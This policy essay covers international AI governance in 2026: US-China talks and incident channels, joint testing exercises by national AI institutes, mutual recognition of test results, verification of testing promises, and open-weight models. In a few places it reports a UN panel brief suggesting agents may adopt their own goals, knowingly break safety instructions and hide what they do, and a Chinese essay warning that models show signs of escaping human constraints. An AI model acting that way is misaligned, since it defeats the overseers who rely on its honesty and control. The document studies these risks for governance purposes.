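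When the G7 leaders met at Evian in June, they found it easiest to agree on protecting children. They called for age-appropriate AI systems and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child abuse. Their discussions of frontier AI covered supply chains and incident sharing, but the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima reporting framework that their own ministers had updated in May. Even these seven friendly governments and the EU found it harder to agree on what frontier developers should disclose.

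A narrow list would leave discrimination, surveillance and jobs to national law, which in many countries does not cover them. Campaigners on these issues have some reason to fear that governments would announce an agreement on pathogens and consider the subject closed.

### Why both powers signed in New Delhi

The United States and China signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but neither signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call in September or the Paris Call in November. Differences in the texts' content, wording, hosts or timing could explain why.

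Timing explains little of the disagreement. The summer's security incidents should have made governments more willing to sign texts on control. American and Chinese ministers could still agree on a common text, as they did with the G20 innovation statement in Chapel Hill less than three weeks before the Finnish-Norwegian Call appeared. However, the two governments may have wanted to keep the subject for bilateral talks. Xi was in Washington within days of the Call, and Trump was in Shenzhen ten days after the Paris meeting.

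Wording also explains little of the disagreement between states. The Paris Call is no more binding than the New Delhi declaration, so a government that objected only to binding language could have signed both.

The host has more influence, but neither the United States nor China refuses on principle to sign a text written by a European host, since both signed at Bletchley. China also signed in Paris in 2025, when France co-hosted and the subject was inclusive AI. Under Trump, the United States has not signed any demanding text on frontier safety at a summit hosted by another country.

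The content of the texts is the best explanation, at least for the United States. It has signed texts on adoption, growth and the protection of technology, but not those that might let other states or an international body judge American developers. It accepts outside checks when it arranges them itself, as it did in the White House's Joint Commitment eight days after the Finnish-Norwegian Call. It therefore seems to object to foreign authority over the checks.

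China's position is harder to explain. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China supports a central role for the UN and does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. The Call asked UN members to explore such an institution. Chinese officials may have disliked a text drafted by a group of mostly Western states, or worried about what mandatory testing would mean for developers that release their weights. They may also have seen no reason to accept obligations that the United States had refused. The record is consistent with all three explanations and does not favor any of them.

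The conclusion about content is tentative because there are only a handful of texts to compare. The host and the content also tend to change together, since Finland, for example, was unlikely to circulate a declaration about trade in chips. A better test would be a text on testing frontier models that the UN drafted with both powers taking part. The G20 may produce something close to this in 2027.

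### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other when they met at the White House in September. The two governments' statements, set out in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI". The administration uses "SI" for the technology in general, so the two sides probably mean the same thing. Neither statement defines an incident, though the reporting channel needs a definition.

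Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

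By November the American side was describing a wider agenda. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries would share methods for testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a fuller version of the same report, specifies that he meant tests of advanced models before release. Officials who compared such tests would in effect be discussing a safety standard. Bessent also said that the talks should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

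After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. At one point he said the agreement covered "any military decisions", and at another only "major military actions", which would leave out, for example, a drone that selects a single vehicle. The new understanding extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's foreign ministry recorded both leaders' support for cooperation on AI but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

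These talks are good evidence that both governments think an AI incident in one country could harm the other or set off a crisis, but they don't show that either will accept common requirements for developers. Nobody has said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American bank, what the two sides have published would allow Beijing to tell Washington within the hour, wait until it had investigated, or decide that the event was not serious enough to mention.

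Competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see those curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as threats to the détente. Rivals can still keep a crisis channel open. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They kept building missiles, but they also signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that summer.

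### Beijing's warning and the new Congress

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

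The party uses *Qiushi* to tell officials which ideas are acceptable, so the journal's editors would not have published such a warning by mistake. An official who wants stricter testing can now quote it. In terms of the two-state example, the essay suggests that some people in Beijing now expect an accident to do more harm than they did before. It does not bind the government or Chinese developers. It may also have been written partly for foreign readers, since it supports China's case for global governance, which Washington currently rejects. A rule requiring Chinese developers to test their models before releasing the weights would be much better evidence of concern about accidents, because China would have to give something up to adopt it.

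In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts hearings and subpoenas on AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the publication Transformer, judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. It also finds that AI does not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result was not a popular mandate for international rules.

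Congress has limited power over the American position abroad. The president decides which declarations to sign. A treaty requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need Republican votes for either. Democrats can more easily question officials about the talks with China, demand documents from developers and attach conditions to spending bills that Trump wants to sign.

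An American law could still change foreign policy indirectly, because companies that face strict rules at home want their foreign rivals to face them too. This happened with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most of their use in aerosol sprays in 1978, years before many other countries acted. By 1986 American producers expected further rules at home and supported international limits, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol a year later. Those producers could hope to sell substitutes, and armies did not depend on aerosol sprays. Even so, if Congress required frontier developers to test their models before release, the fear of losing to China would give those developers, and perhaps the White House, a reason to ask Beijing for the same requirement.

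## Testing and checking across borders

If the United States and China both required developers to test frontier models before release, each government would still have to decide whether to believe the other's tests. They would need comparable tests, so that two institutes examining the same model get results that mean the same thing. They might also want mutual recognition, an agreement by which one state accepts tests done or certificates issued in another. Finally, they would need verification that developers and governments were keeping their commitments.

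Shared tests, acceptance of foreign results and checks on developers can each exist without the others. Britain and Japan could run the same tests and get the same scores, but Japan could still require every developer to repeat the tests in Tokyo. Japan could also accept British results without anyone checking whether developers in Britain had submitted all their models. An inspector could confirm that a test took place before a model's release even if Japanese officials could not interpret the result.

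### The international testing network

Government testing institutes work to make their tests comparable through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became its coordinator. Members now focus on the science of measurement and guidance for independent evaluators.

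The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint exercises. In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public question sets (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, November 2024).

| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
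| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The three teams shared code and read each other's records to find out why the mathematics scores differed. The causes were mundane differences in how the software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much the model was allowed to write. In reading comprehension, the teams had deliberately written different instructions. The US team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the wording. With a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed the US team's test and failed the UK and Singapore teams' tests.

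Singapore led the next exercise, in February 2025, which covered ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. The institutes tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would refuse to help with crimes, privacy violations and copyright infringement, and whether they could resist attempts to override their instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked its grades. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, most often because an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

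Local law also affected the results. One question was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer there would have been harmless.

In July 2025 the members moved on to testing agents. *International joint testing exercise*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages that tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The better of the two models behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its best language. The AI graders disagreed with people in 23% to 28% of cases. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office also tested two other models on hacking tasks, varying settings such as the number of attempts an agent got.

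These later exercises mostly compared languages, graders and settings, so the pilot remains the clearest evidence of how much institutes differ. That evidence is limited because the pilot used school mathematics, which is much easier to score than an attack on a hospital. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published exercise after the one in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part.

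The institutes that led each exercise ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of labour. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice their errors had the least control over them.

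The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide deals with part of the comparability problem. It recommends that evaluators always grade answers in the same way, but lets them word questions differently if they want to find out the most a model can do. It does not cover agents, attempts to defeat safeguards or a model's tendency to misbehave, which are central to most decisions about frontier safety. It also does not cover how to interpret results.

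### The UN scientific panel

Governments that agree on a test score may still disagree about what it means. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give them a shared account of the evidence. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and come from every region. Two are from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

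The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a scientific rather than regulatory role, and its preliminary report (2026) describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The report represents a broad consensus, so no member has to endorse every point. It finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves, which bears directly on mutual recognition.

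The panel's September brief on the attack on Hugging Face shows its usefulness most clearly. United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises two explanations. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel kept its findings about the incident separate from what more capable agents might do. It also defined loss of control, and American and Chinese officials setting up an incident channel could adopt that definition, which neither side wrote.

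The UN's AI panel mainly assesses evidence that others have produced, so it cannot settle whether an unreleased model is safe. *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

### Accepting another country's result

Suppose Britain's institute tests a new American model on 100 simulated break-ins to company networks and reports that the model completed 12, and suppose Japan admits only models that complete fewer than 20. Japanese officials would have to find out at least four things before accepting the British result. The figures in the table are invented.

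| Question | What the answer might be | How it could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did Britain test? | The July version, but the developer now sells an October update | The update might complete 25 tasks, so Japan would need a new test |
| Which tools could the model use? | No software for scanning networks | With free software that any attacker can download, it might complete 22 |
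| How much effort did the testers make? | One attempt at each task | More attempts could take it past 20 |
| How did they score the results? | They counted 42 tasks with faulty software as failures | Without those tasks, the model completed 12 of 58, or 21% |

Effort could matter most. If the model had the same 12% chance of success on every attempt at every task, giving it ten attempts at each would raise the number of tasks it completed at least once from 12 to about 72. The real increase would be smaller, because some tasks would be beyond the model however often it tried. Extra effort also stops helping at some point. When the institutes doubled the amount of text agents could process in the July 2025 hacking tests, the agents completed almost no additional tasks.

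Software faults are also a realistic worry. UK AISI reports that agents in those tests ran into faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, so excluding them all would overstate the model's ability. Scoring mistakes can also exaggerate the danger. If an AI grader had counted five convincing plans as completed break-ins, the true British result would be seven.

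Britain would therefore have to send Japan more than a test score. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators share their aims and methods as fully as they can but withhold dangerous data and ways around safeguards. Japanese specialists would probably need to see some of the withheld material in confidence. They could also repeat 20 of the tasks, which would reveal a large error but not a small one.

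Chemical safety offers a good precedent for mutual recognition. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country, and governments review each other's inspection systems. Each government still decides whether to allow a chemical.

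Japan could likewise accept British data on hacking while keeping its own limit of 20. Japan would be wise to test Japanese-language safeguards itself, because the AI grader often went wrong in that language. The signatories of the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, also called the Paris Call, recognise the network's role in making methods and results more comparable, but do not promise to accept anyone's results, according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands.

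Countries without a well-equipped institute would gain most from mutual recognition, but they are the least able to spot a bad test. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. A lack of computing power is another obstacle. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that lack them, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Kenya could use such a pool to repeat a British test if the developer gave it the model.

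### Verifying a promise to test

Two rival states might agree that no frontier model may be widely used, even inside the company that made it, until it has passed an agreed test. Each would want evidence that did not depend on the other's word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a developer has declared and checking that it has left nothing out.

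Developers would first declare their models, stating when they trained each one, how much computing power they used and how it did in the test. They would also supply a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could check what a developer declared, but the developer could leave a model out of the declaration.

Inspectors could then repeat the test and compare the fingerprint with those of the models running in the developer's data centres. They could miss a model that staff switched on after the inspectors left, or one running at a site they did not know about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore includes challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. It would also let the United States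 and China each verify compliance independently.

Records of computing use help to reveal undeclared models. For example, a data centre with 100,000 AI chips has 9 million chip-days available in 90 days. If the developer accounts for 5 million in training, 3 million in serving customers and 500,000 in repairs and idle time, 500,000 are missing. That is enough to run more than 5,500 chips for the whole period, and Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands of chips over several months as large-scale. But the developer could describe the work falsely in its records, and smaller activities could go undetected within the margin of error.

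Whistleblowers can reveal information that is missing from the records. A state could protect them by guaranteeing asylum and providing reporting channels that resist surveillance, and inspectors could interview other staff in neutral places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that both methods could be ready in less than a year. They might still fail if a violation required only a few loyal people, or if employees feared for relatives at home.

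Checks built into or attached to chips could eventually be more precise and reveal less about a developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues believe someone could evade them until researchers solve several technical problems. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on people and paperwork. Those might be enough for models on public sale, since anyone can compare the release date with the test date. They would provide much weaker evidence about models that developers use only internally.

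### Why a model is harder to count than a missile

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Satellites can photograph missile silos and launch vehicles, and a reactor needs a large building, cooling and nuclear fuel. A model, by contrast, is a file that an engineer can copy to another country in hours, leaving the original where inspectors last saw it. Counting copies would not measure the danger either, because the same file becomes more capable when someone trains it further or gives it better tools.

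Most proposals therefore count chips instead. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 leading chips, but may miss smaller ones. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model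 fell tenfold, 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building might be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would become impossible before the other checks failed.

### Lessons from existing institutions

The signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian Call want to explore an international institution. Its design would depend on what gives it authority, whom it can inspect and what happens to a state that fails to comply. The table compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the aviation audits of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering.

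| Body | Legal basis | Access | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Its own statute, plus safeguards agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires | Inspectors visit declared nuclear sites; wider access depends on an optional protocol | It reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
| ICAO audits | The 1944 Chicago Convention | Auditors examine how a state supervises its airlines | It publishes serious concerns, and other states can restrict flights |
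| FATF | A political agreement, not a treaty | Experts from other governments review a state's laws and how it applies them | It publicly lists weak performers, and banks treat them with suspicion |
| Proposed AI institution | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided; it could convene states |

People most often propose the IAEA as a model for an AI institution, but its sanction, referral to the UN Security Council, would be nearly useless against the two main AI powers, because the United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions. States can also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did in 2003. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 depended on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers as well as inspectors' instruments. An AI institution could still copy the IAEA's permanent technical staff and its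 separation of inspection from punishment.

ICAO's practice of auditing national aviation authorities rather than individual airlines would suit AI better. After its auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. An AI institution could similarly check whether Britain's institute was competent and independent enough for other countries to accept its tests. But a country first needs an authority with real powers, and the British institute still depends on developers cooperating voluntarily.

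The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) could be the easiest model to imitate because states can start without ratifying anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this approach as a possible route to common national rules, such as requiring cloud companies to know who their customers are. Governments could review each other's systems for testing AI and demand extra tests of models from countries that did badly. FATF's lists hurt the countries on them because banks almost everywhere need to deal with banks in the large economies that back FATF. An AI group without the United States could threaten little harm of this kind, though the EU's market would give it some influence.

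A sensible first version might therefore combine governments' reviews of each other, as in FATF, with audits of national institutes, as in aviation. Members could add inspections of data centres later if the United States and China both agreed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that many researchers also prefer combining features of several institutions to copying one.

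### Open-weight models

Open weights make testing easier because any institute with enough chips can download the same model, repeat another country's test and examine the model's internals. This is one reason joint exercises have relied on open-weight models. Poorer countries can also build on them. In a November brief, the UN panel recommended adapting open-weight models to local needs as one route to national AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

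Most of the checks described above stop working once a developer releases a model's weights for download. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, so inspectors have some chance of noticing it, but running a copy of the trained model may take only a few chips. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, and test results for the original are then a poor guide to how the altered copy will behave. A government can ask websites to stop hosting the weights and cloud companies to refuse to run the model, but neither step will erase the copies people already have.

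States can act on a test result only until a model's weights are published, and one developer's decision to publish affects every state. Suppose a Chinese developer plans to publish a model that can find flaws in hospital software. It could first offer the model only through its own servers for three months, while institutes in China, Kenya and France tested the weights with the safeguards removed. If they found a serious danger, the developer could keep the weights private. It would lose some customers because of the delay, and the institutes would have to protect the weights from theft. A clean result would still not rule out dangers that appeared when users trained the model further.

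*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine safety and suggests an international body that would set standards and certify compliance through features built into chips. Such features could help in new data centres, but chips already in use may lack them, so they could not replace testing before release.

### Models that foreigners cannot test

The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models showed that a government can keep a model from foreign customers. A government could also keep it from foreign evaluators. If the model is good at breaking into networks, the government has an obvious reason to restrict access, but an agent running in California can still reach a database in Australia. Other countries would then bear part of the risk without being able to measure it.

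The home government could let visiting evaluators test the model in a secure room. They would need enough time and the right tools, and might have to leave their notes behind. The government could instead let evaluators send questions from abroad. That would protect the weights, but the developer might see secret test questions and train the next model to answer them. It would be easiest for the home institute to run the tests and share a summary, but its allies would then be relying on a result they could not repeat.

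Joint exercises would make such a summary more believable. If American and Japanese institutes had tested ten public models and closely agreed on all of them, Japan would have some reason to trust the American result for an eleventh model that Japan could not see. That reason would be weaker if the model mattered to American military plans, because officials would have more to gain by hiding a bad result. China would probably give the summary little weight in any case.

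A government that refused others all access to a withheld model could still notify them when the model crossed an agreed capability threshold. Foreign hospitals and banks could then strengthen their defences without learning how the model works.
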